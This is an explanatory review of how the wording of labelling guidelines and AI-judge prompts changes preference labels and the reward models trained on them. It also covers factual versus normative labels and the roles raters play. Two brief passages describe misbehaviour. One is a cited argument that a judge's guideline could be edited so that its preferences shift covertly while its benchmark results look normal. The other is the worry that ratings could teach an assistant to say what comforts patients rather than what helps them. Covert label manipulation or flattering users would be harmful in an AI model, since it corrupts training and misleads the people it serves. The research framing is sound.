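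|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 1.70 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 49% | −0.04 |
| 20% | 28% | −0.96 |
| 0% | 14% | −1.85 |

An equal mixture produces a near tie, although the answers to each question showed a clear favourite. The language model then gets almost no signal about which response to prefer, so a minor difference in style could determine which one it favours. An 80/20 mixture favours A, but only half as strongly as the helpfulness answers alone.

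The acid beats the plunger only when more than about 51% of the labels are helpfulness labels. The trade-off between helpfulness and safety therefore depends on how many labels of each kind the developer happened to buy. Developers can choose the proportions deliberately, but someone who reuses a public dataset may not know what they are.

Real datasets rarely contain answers to both questions for the same pair. Anthropic's workers, for example, wrote different requests for the two questions. A reward model can partly distinguish the two tasks by the request, and learn to give safety more weight when a request looks malicious. The merging problem should therefore be worst for requests like the one about the drain, which could appear in either task.

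The simplest precaution is to store the question with each label. A developer can then train a separate reward model for each question, as Meta did for helpfulness and safety, or include the question in the model's input. The same problem arises when developers add cheap AI labels to a smaller set of human ones. If AI labels outnumber human ones four to one, an uncorrected mixture mostly reflects the AI judge's preferences. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that correcting for the AI judge's bias gave better results than mixing the two kinds of label without correction.

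### Guidelines as prompts for AI judges

An AI judge receives its guideline as a prompt, which makes wording effects easier to study. Researchers can label thousands of responses under one prompt, relabel them under another, and train a model on each set of labels. Wording may also affect an AI judge's labels more, because a single judge applies its interpretation of the prompt to the whole dataset, whereas human annotators may interpret the same guideline in different ways.

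*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six labelling prompts this way. The judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored responses from 0 to 9. The simplest prompt showed it one response at a time and asked it to score "overall quality". The other five showed two responses together. Some of these asked for a brief explanation, and some added a general scoring guideline in which, for example, 6 or 7 meant a strong response with minor room for improvement. The most detailed prompt replaced this guideline with several yes-or-no questions that a smaller model had written for each request.

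The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). This method trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They then tested the trained models on five benchmarks. They repeated the comparison with a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and with a different set of requests. The untrained model averaged 34.03. These are the averages after training, calculated from the scores on the five benchmarks (three of the averages printed in the paper differ slightly):

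| Labelling prompt | Llama judge | Qwen judge | Llama judge, other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response, no guideline | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 |
| Two responses, no guideline | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.34 |
| Two responses, explanation | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 |
| Two responses, general guideline | 41.30 | 41.79 | 41.35 |
| Two responses, general guideline and explanation | 41.23 | 41.04 | 41.93 |
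| Two responses, yes-or-no questions and explanation | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 |

The simplest prompt performed best all three times, and the most detailed one performed worst. The researchers conclude that minimal prompts work better because they let the judge use its own judgment.

The results don't fully support such a broad conclusion. With the Llama judge, the simplest prompt scored 3.12 points higher than the most detailed one, but 1.98 points of that gap appeared when the judge saw two responses together without a guideline. Adding the general guideline raised the average in some comparisons and lowered it in others. Only the yes-or-no questions consistently did worse, by 0.2 to 1.4 points compared with the general guideline and explanation. The researchers didn't test a guideline with the best format, which showed the judge one response at a time, so they can't say whether it would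 have lowered the score there.

The yes-or-no questions may also have been poor, since a model with only 8 billion parameters wrote them. And the general guideline described the points on the scale but not what makes a response good. We can't learn much from either about a guideline like HelpSteer3's, in which people had worked out the priorities and illustrated them with examples. Earlier, Nakamura and colleagues found that classification rules slightly improved AI labels on political texts, where the task was to decide whether a text fitted a category.

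Other details make the size of the effect uncertain. The paper gives a single score for each prompt on each benchmark, without error bars, so differences of less than a point could be due to chance. The labels were highly consistent across the six prompts. The requests and the number of pairs were the same, but the researchers built the pairs from the judge's scores, so a new prompt could change which responses they paired as well as which one won.

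The effect also varied across benchmarks. With the Llama judge, the most detailed prompt lowered the score by 4.2 points on ArenaHard, where another AI judge compares answers, but by only 0.6 points on Eurus, which mainly checks answers to maths, coding and reasoning problems. Some of the simplest labelling prompt's advantage could come from asking about overall quality, which is close to what the AI judges in several benchmarks assess.

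*RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found detailed criteria more useful than *AIR* did. Its AI judge scored responses using key features chosen for each request, and agreed with unanimous human annotators on 84.7% of helpfulness comparisons and 97.6% of harmlessness comparisons. Agreement was lower with a single-stage scoring prompt. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because *RMB* measured agreement with people, while *AIR* measured how well models performed after training on the labels.

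*Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares small models trained on AI labels produced in two ways. In one, the judge applied written principles picked at random, as in *Constitutional AI*. In the other, it reasoned before choosing and saw each pair in both orders. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the win rate over the untrained model was 79% with the principles and 83% with the reasoning method on harmlessness, 85% and 86% on helpfulness, and 75% and 80% on summaries. Because the reasoning, the handling of order and the criteria all changed together, the result is weak evidence about the effect of the principles' wording.

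### Rewording an AI judge's prompt

Prompts with the same meaning can also produce different labels. For each task, Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated how much less often a judge's answers matched across rewordings than across exact repeats:

| Task | Average drop in agreement caused by rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Judging whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
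| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

For preference choices, the drop varied widely between models. It was 13.1 points for Llama 4 Scout and 0.4 for Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with itself slightly more across wordings than across repeats. The researchers treated any drop under 2 points as too small to matter. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, they could not establish that the average drop exceeded 2 points.

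Coherence ratings changed most, largely because a five-point scale gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When the researchers merged the ratings into high and low, the drop shrank to 7.4 points. Scores can also change without affecting preferences. If a new wording makes a judge give every response one more point, all its scores change but its preferences stay the same. The large change in ratings therefore need not conflict with the result in *AIR*, where separate scores on a ten-point scale produced the best models.

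*The Coin Flip Judge?* found a larger effect on a much smaller sample. It tested two equivalent prompts on ten questions with two older OpenAI models, and collected each verdict 20 times. The majority verdict differed between the prompts for five of the 20 combinations of judge and question (25%). The paired responses were deliberately close in quality, so a majority could easily change by chance.

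Neither test can show what a model would learn from the changed labels, partly because both count changes without measuring their direction. Suppose a new wording changes 1,200 labels in a set of 30,000 pairs, or 4%. If 600 of the changes favour longer responses and 600 favour shorter ones, the reward model gets slightly noisier data. If all 1,200 favour longer responses, it learns a stronger preference for length. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) argues that someone could cause this second kind of change by editing a judge's guideline so that the judge's preferences shift in a chosen direction while its benchmark results still look normal, and that a model trained on the labels would learn the shift.

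### Showing the criteria to the model during training

A guideline's text can also affect training when the labels stay the same. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the question raters answered, but a developer can add the criteria to the model's input. *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with DPO by placing a written list of qualities to prefer and avoid before both responses in a pair. The list was included less and less often during training and removed for most tests.

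To see whether the list made a difference, they used 7,253 pairs to compare the directions in which training would adjust the model with and without it. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.74 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The list therefore substantially changed what the model would learn from the same labels.

Compared with ordinary DPO, adding the criteria improved some results and worsened others, depending on the model and the dataset. Chen and colleagues also let a model revise the criteria after looking at its own mistakes, then compared further training under the old and new versions. The edit they retested had mixed effects, and some of the feedback used to make it came from items that were also in the final test.

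One of their datasets was HelpSteer3, whose raters had followed a different guideline. The model therefore received one set of criteria alongside choices people had made under another. Giving it the raters' question and guideline would better test whether this method can keep different questions separate in a merged dataset.

### The missing experiment with human raters

For recent language models, there is better evidence about AI judges than about human raters. Rewording a prompt changes some of the labels that 2026 models produce, and *AIR* found that a different labelling prompt and format changed the performance of a 2024 model. The human experiment closest to preference training is the grid-world study, in which changing the question changed the rewards learned from people's choices about paths on a map. No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to one of two guidelines,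 had them label the same AI responses, and then trained current language models on each set of labels.

Such an experiment would need at least three groups of raters, two working separately under the same guideline and a third using a different one. The researchers would train several reward models on each group's labels and compare the models' scores on new responses. If the third group's models differed from the others no more than the first two groups' models differed from each other, the change in wording had no detectable effect on what the models learned. If the third group's models differed more, the researchers could train a language model with each reward model and check whether the answers differed in ways they would expect from the new wording, such as being longer or more cautious.

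## When wording defines the target and when it biases the labels

An experiment can show that two wordings produce different labels without showing which labels a developer should use. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some people whether an item had certain features and others whether it broke a rule against those features, two questions that seem as if they should get the same answers.

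### Features and violations

The researchers wrote four fictional policies. Each listed three features, and an item broke the policy if it had any of them:

| Setting | Items | Features that break the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photos of outfits, under an office or school dress code | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meal | Photos of food, under a school meal policy | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
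| Pet | Photos of dogs, under an apartment building's pet code | Large size; poor grooming; an aggressive appearance |
| Comment | Online comments, under a forum's guidelines | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

Each setting had 2,000 items. In the factual condition, workers on Mechanical Turk said whether each feature was present, without seeing the policy. The researchers then applied the policy themselves and counted a violation if the worker had reported any feature. In the normative condition, workers read the policy, said whether the item broke it, and picked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled every item in each condition. (The researchers call the factual condition "descriptive", but it differs from the descriptive guidelines described earlier, which ask for a rater's own view.)

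For each item, the researchers compared the share of workers in each condition whose answers implied a violation. The average absolute gap between the conditions was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 points for meals and dogs. For most items, the share was higher in the factual condition. When gaps in opposite directions were allowed to cancel out, the average share was still 15 to 20 points higher in that condition for meals and dogs, and up to 8 points higher for clothing and comments. Workers in the factual condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often.

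Borderline items generally showed larger effects. The conditions differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals, and on 63.3% of the meals on which workers in the factual condition had disagreed. They differed significantly on only 3.5% of the comments, no more than chance could produce at the 5% level, so the evidence about comments comes from the average across all of them.

The researchers tested whether the labels differed because workers who read the policy knew more about the situation. A skirt, for example, might seem short for an office but not for a party. A third group answered the factual questions after learning the context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. Their labels still differed significantly from the normative ones. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference to the factual answers. For comments, it increased the share of items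 with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%.

### Why people might be more lenient about rules

Balagopalan told MIT News, in *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations* (2023), that the team hadn't explicitly tested the cause. The paper suggests that people worry more about a false accusation than about a mistaken description. A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a worker thinks that a meal is high in sugar with probability p. Let F be the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missing a violation. Reporting a violation has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and reporting none has an expected cost of pM. The worker should therefore report a violation when:

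p > F/(F + M)

If a false accusation is as bad as a missed violation, the cutoff is 50%. If it is twice as bad, the cutoff is 67%. Someone who is 60% sure that the meal is high in sugar would then say that it is, but not that it breaks the policy.

The scoring method may also have widened the gap, because three questions give a careless worker three chances to say "yes" by mistake. If workers wrongly report 5% of absent features, about 14% of items with no forbidden features are scored as violations (1 − 0.95³). A single question with the same error rate would produce 5%. The scoring method can't directly explain why workers in the normative condition reported the individual features less often, but people who had just said "no violation" had little reason to report any. On a subsample, asking about the features first didn't significantly change the violation judgments.

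The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers filled the conditions by releasing batches of work one after another instead of assigning workers at random, so different kinds of people may have joined each one. The gap persisted when they controlled for age and gender, but they had this information for only some workers. They also chose items that arguably had at least one of the features. A random sample would contain more clear cases, so the gap would probably be smaller.

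### Harsher models

Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels, then tested them on normative labels for new items. In all four settings, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as that from adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the training data.

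For comments, switching from factual to normative labels raised the accuracy of ALBERT, a small language model, by 5.54%. Keeping the factual labels and switching to BERT, a larger model, raised accuracy by only 2.12%. But these results varied a lot between training runs, and so did the ranking of the two models.

The test labels came from the normative question, which gave models trained on normative labels an advantage. If the researchers had tested on factual labels instead, those models would presumably have looked too lenient. The comparison shows that answers to one question are a poor substitute for answers to the other, but not which answers are right.

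Balagopalan and colleagues say the normative labels are arguably the correct ones for a system meant to reproduce human judgments. They point out that many institutions reach a verdict first and give reasons later, if at all, so establishing the facts and then applying a rule isn't obviously the proper order. This argument is reasonable if a developer wants to imitate human judges, but weaker if the developer wants a rule applied more evenly than people apply it.

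### A test for bias

The experiment suggests three checks for any two wordings:

1. State what the labels are for.
2. Ask whether both wordings request the same judgment. If a careful rater could answer them differently without contradiction, they have different targets.
3. Find an outside criterion, meaning a measure of the target that doesn't depend on either wording, and see which labels predict it better.

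Suppose a health researcher wants to know how much fried food schools serve. The factual question fits that purpose, and the researcher could check the labels against kitchen records. If a school wants to automate its lunch inspector's decisions, the normative question fits better, and the school could compare the labels with the inspector's past decisions.

It's less clear whether the two questions call for the same judgment. Balagopalan and colleagues say the questions should logically produce the same result, and they treat the gap as measurement error. But if the normative question leads people to consider the consequences of an accusation, it calls for a decision as well as a description.

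An outside criterion doesn't always settle the matter either. Suppose a school weighs and analyses 1,000 meals and finds that 300 break its policy. The two sets of labels might compare like this:

| Labels | Meals flagged | Violations missed | False alarms | Total errors | Total if a missed violation counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 400 | 10 | 110 | 120 | 140 |
| Normative | 250 | 70 | 20 | 90 | 230 |

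Which wording is better depends on how much each kind of error matters to the school. The normative labels contain fewer errors, but the school should prefer the factual labels if it considers a missed violation more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

### Three pairs of questions

"Which response is more helpful?" and "Which response is less harmful?" are about different qualities, so a difference between their labels is not a sign of bias. In the example about the blocked drain, the advice to use acid can be both more helpful and more harmful. Each question can still measure its target badly. If raters call longer answers more helpful, but shorter answers clear more drains, the helpfulness labels are biased for a developer who wants answers that work. Labels also mislead when a developer collects them for one purpose and uses them for another, for example by treating the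 less harmful response as the better one overall.

"Is this offensive to you?" and "Could this offend anyone?" also have different targets, so the 0.22 gap that Sap and colleagues found between the answers doesn't mean either question is biased. A forum that wants to know what share of its members a post would upset can ask a representative sample the "to you" question, and could compare the answers with the share of members who hide the post.

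A textbook publisher might want to catch passages that even a few parents would object to. The "anyone" question comes closer to that purpose, but it leaves raters to choose the threshold. The publisher would do better to specify one in the question, for example by asking whether more than one parent in 100 would object, and check a sample of the answers against a survey of parents.

Two paraphrases of one question should get the same answers. Balagopalan and colleagues tested such a pair on a subsample of their items, asking either whether an item violated the policy or whether it complied, and found no significant difference. If people had instead said that 30% of meals violated the policy and 40% failed to comply with it, at least one figure would have to be wrong, because a meal that fails to comply violates the policy. The developer would then know that there was a bias, but would need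 an outside criterion to tell which wording was closer to the truth.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether two wordings mean the same thing. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) asked language models what outcome each person should get if the model were the sole decision-maker, and what outcome each was "most likely to get" in the real world, then measured the gap between the two sets of answers. Removing "should" from the first question made almost no difference, but removing "likely" from the second reduced the gap for several models, including from 0.51 to 0.06 for GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers think the models began to read the shortened question, "what does each get?", as partly about what people ought to get. These comparisons used only 20 scenarios per subject area, and people may not read the questions as the models did.

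### Three roles for raters

The raters' job also depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers are free to overrule them.

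When labels serve as evidence, designers learn something new from the raters. This could be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's views, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence are irrational, even if they disagree with it.

Under authority, the raters' decision counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". He argues that they must be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the designers probably also have to agree to accept the raters' decisions.

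Suppose a developer adds a sentence to its guideline: "When in doubt, choose the more cautious response." The share of raters who choose a frank answer over a cautious one falls from 60% to 45%. Whether this is a problem depends on the role:

| Role | A question that fits the role, from Coyne | How to judge the 15-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | Acceptable if the company wants caution, because the sentence has taught raters its policy |
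| Evidence about a fact | Whether an output is true, given what the rater knows | A fault if it makes raters reject accurate answers |
| Evidence about a community | Whether most people would find an output offensive | A fault, because the community's views haven't changed |
| Authority | Whether the system should be able to produce an output | A fault if the designers are steering a decision they had handed over |

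The same reasoning applies to the leniency in the rule experiment. If raters are extending a school's judgment, their leniency is acceptable only if the school wants to excuse close calls. If they are giving evidence about whether a meal contains fried food, the ban shouldn't affect their answer. If they have the authority to decide, they may give the benefit of the doubt, as a jury does.

Coyne points out that an instruction to evaluate whether an output is offensive fits all three roles. Some raters may then follow what they think is company policy, while others give their own opinion or guess at the public's. Coyne calls this "fragmentation" and suggests that it may partly explain why raters often agree so little. In one of his examples, OpenAI told InstructGPT raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standards.

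The raters' role also affects how a developer should check and combine the labels. Under extension, it makes sense to compare raters' answers with the designers' own. Agreement between raters is a useful check under extension or when raters are giving evidence about a fact. It is a poor check when they represent a community, because their disagreement is then information, as it is under a descriptive guideline. For the same reason, a majority vote can be enough for a factual question, but a developer who wants to learn what a community thinks should keep the full split of opinion.

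Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He classes Anthropic's helpful and harmless data as evidence because Bai and colleagues let workers interpret the criteria. But Bai and colleagues also discussed hard cases with workers in a chat channel, which mixed the researchers' judgment into the evidence. Coyne accepts that this may have been necessary in practice.

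He is more concerned about companies that misdescribe what their raters do. Suppose a company says the public decides how its chatbot behaves, but drops raters who disagree with its staff. Responsibility for the chatbot's mistakes then seems to pass to the public, although the company has kept control.

Coyne recommends collecting data separately for different qualities. Designers can use extension for a chatbot's tone, evidence about the community for offensiveness, and evidence about facts for medical doses. For political controversies he favours authority, even where the facts are clear. Who won the 2020 US election is a factual question, but he thinks the public should have a say in whether a chatbot answers it or refuses. Designers must still decide how much each quality should count, and Coyne says they must choose one of these roles for that decision too.

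The roles help identify questions that don't fit their purpose, but asking a question doesn't by itself put raters in a role. Asking 40 contractors what a chatbot should be allowed to say gives them no authority if the company selected them for agreeing with its researchers. Coyne also has no experimental evidence that his suggested questions change how raters understand their task, and he leaves the effect of instructions to future research.

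### Is there a correct label?

The test for bias assumes that one wording can be better than another. In *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) dispute part of the usual basis for that assumption. They argue that "ground truth", the machine-learning term for labels that developers treat as correct, always depends on human choices, so any dataset could have turned out differently.

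One of their examples is a model that sorted images of the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its developers merged the types into five, accuracy rose to 92%. Which set of labels is better depends on which differences in terrain matter to the people choosing a landing site. In another example, the makers of a mushroom dataset put species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" category without recording which ones they were. That is sensible for somebody picking mushrooms to eat but bad for somebody studying poisons.

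*Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes a more extreme view, in which ground truth is whatever labellers label. On this view, new wording can't bias the labels, because it redefines what they measure. This is hard to accept for mushrooms, which are poisonous or not regardless of the guideline, but more plausible for preferences. If a rater had no preference between two responses until someone asked, there was no earlier preference for the question to distort. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise describe alignment as aiming at a moving target that asking the question helps form.

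Kern and colleagues leave both possibilities open for their five screen layouts. If each tweet has one true label, they write, layout adds annotation noise. If the labels from every layout are equally valid, the effects are "researcher-induced concept drift", in which the researchers' design changes the concept the labels represent. "Noise" may be misleading, because the errors needn't be random.

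All five groups had the same definitions, so they seem to have been asked for the same judgment. But Kern and colleagues had no outside standard to check the labels against. They declined to treat the tweets' original labels as correct, and they found no layout clearly superior. Evidence about how people reached their answers could still help identify a biased layout. If annotators who saw both labels on one screen stopped after ticking one, they left out labels they would otherwise have given. That would be a good reason to distrust the layout, even without knowing exactly which tweets were hateful.

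Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to study labels without deciding in advance whether there is one truth. They write a rater's true answer as:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the shared answer for item j, and δᵢⱼ is how much rater i's stable interpretation of the item shifts that answer. Every item has one correct label if δ is always zero, but if δ is often large, raters can disagree without anyone being wrong. The recorded label also contains errors, which can come from a difficult item, a rater's habits or a momentary lapse.

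They applied this approach to 500 sentence pairs, for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. When the researchers counted every departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more between items (variance 0.55) than between annotators (0.09). The annotators had also reviewed the labels two months later. When the researchers counted a label as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it, the pattern reversed, with a variance of about 0 for items and 1.41 for annotators. Four people are too few to estimate differences between annotators precisely, but the definition of truth clearly affected where the errors seemed to come from.

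Like the Bradley–Terry model, this model has no term for the wording. If a guideline shifts everyone's answer to an item in the same direction, the shift becomes part of μⱼ and looks like part of the item's true value. Researchers could detect the shift by randomly assigning two wordings and adding a term for the difference, but the size of that term wouldn't show which wording was better.

An item can have several correct ratings and still have wrong ones. For example, the neutral reply about Kanye described earlier has two reasonable readings, but a judge that called it threatening would be wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) assumes that many items have more than one correct rating, but still tries to identify which AI judges are accurate. It reports that the judges that perform best under one way of collecting ratings can be among the worst under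 another.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Högberg and colleagues say that nobody can choose between the two sets of Mars labels without knowing how they will be used, which suggests that someone who does know can choose. Matters of taste, such as whether a chatbot should sound cheerful or formal, may have no outside criterion even when the use is known. Högberg and colleagues advise building several sets of labels for the same problem and comparing the results on each. They accept that this costs more, but argue that it may cost less than relying on a model that doesn't suit its purpose.

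Outside criteria also involve human choices. A building manager can weigh a dog but still has to decide what weight counts as large. A company might judge a health assistant by whether patients come back to it, but they may come back because it comforts them. Ghafouri and colleagues worry about the same problem with ratings, which could teach an assistant to say what feels comforting in the moment instead of what helps patients over time. Because both measures could reward comfort, return visits would be a poor check on the ratings. The patients' health three months later would be a better check. Somebody would still have to decide how to measure it, but it is closer to the assistant's purpose and doesn't depend on the wording of the rating question.
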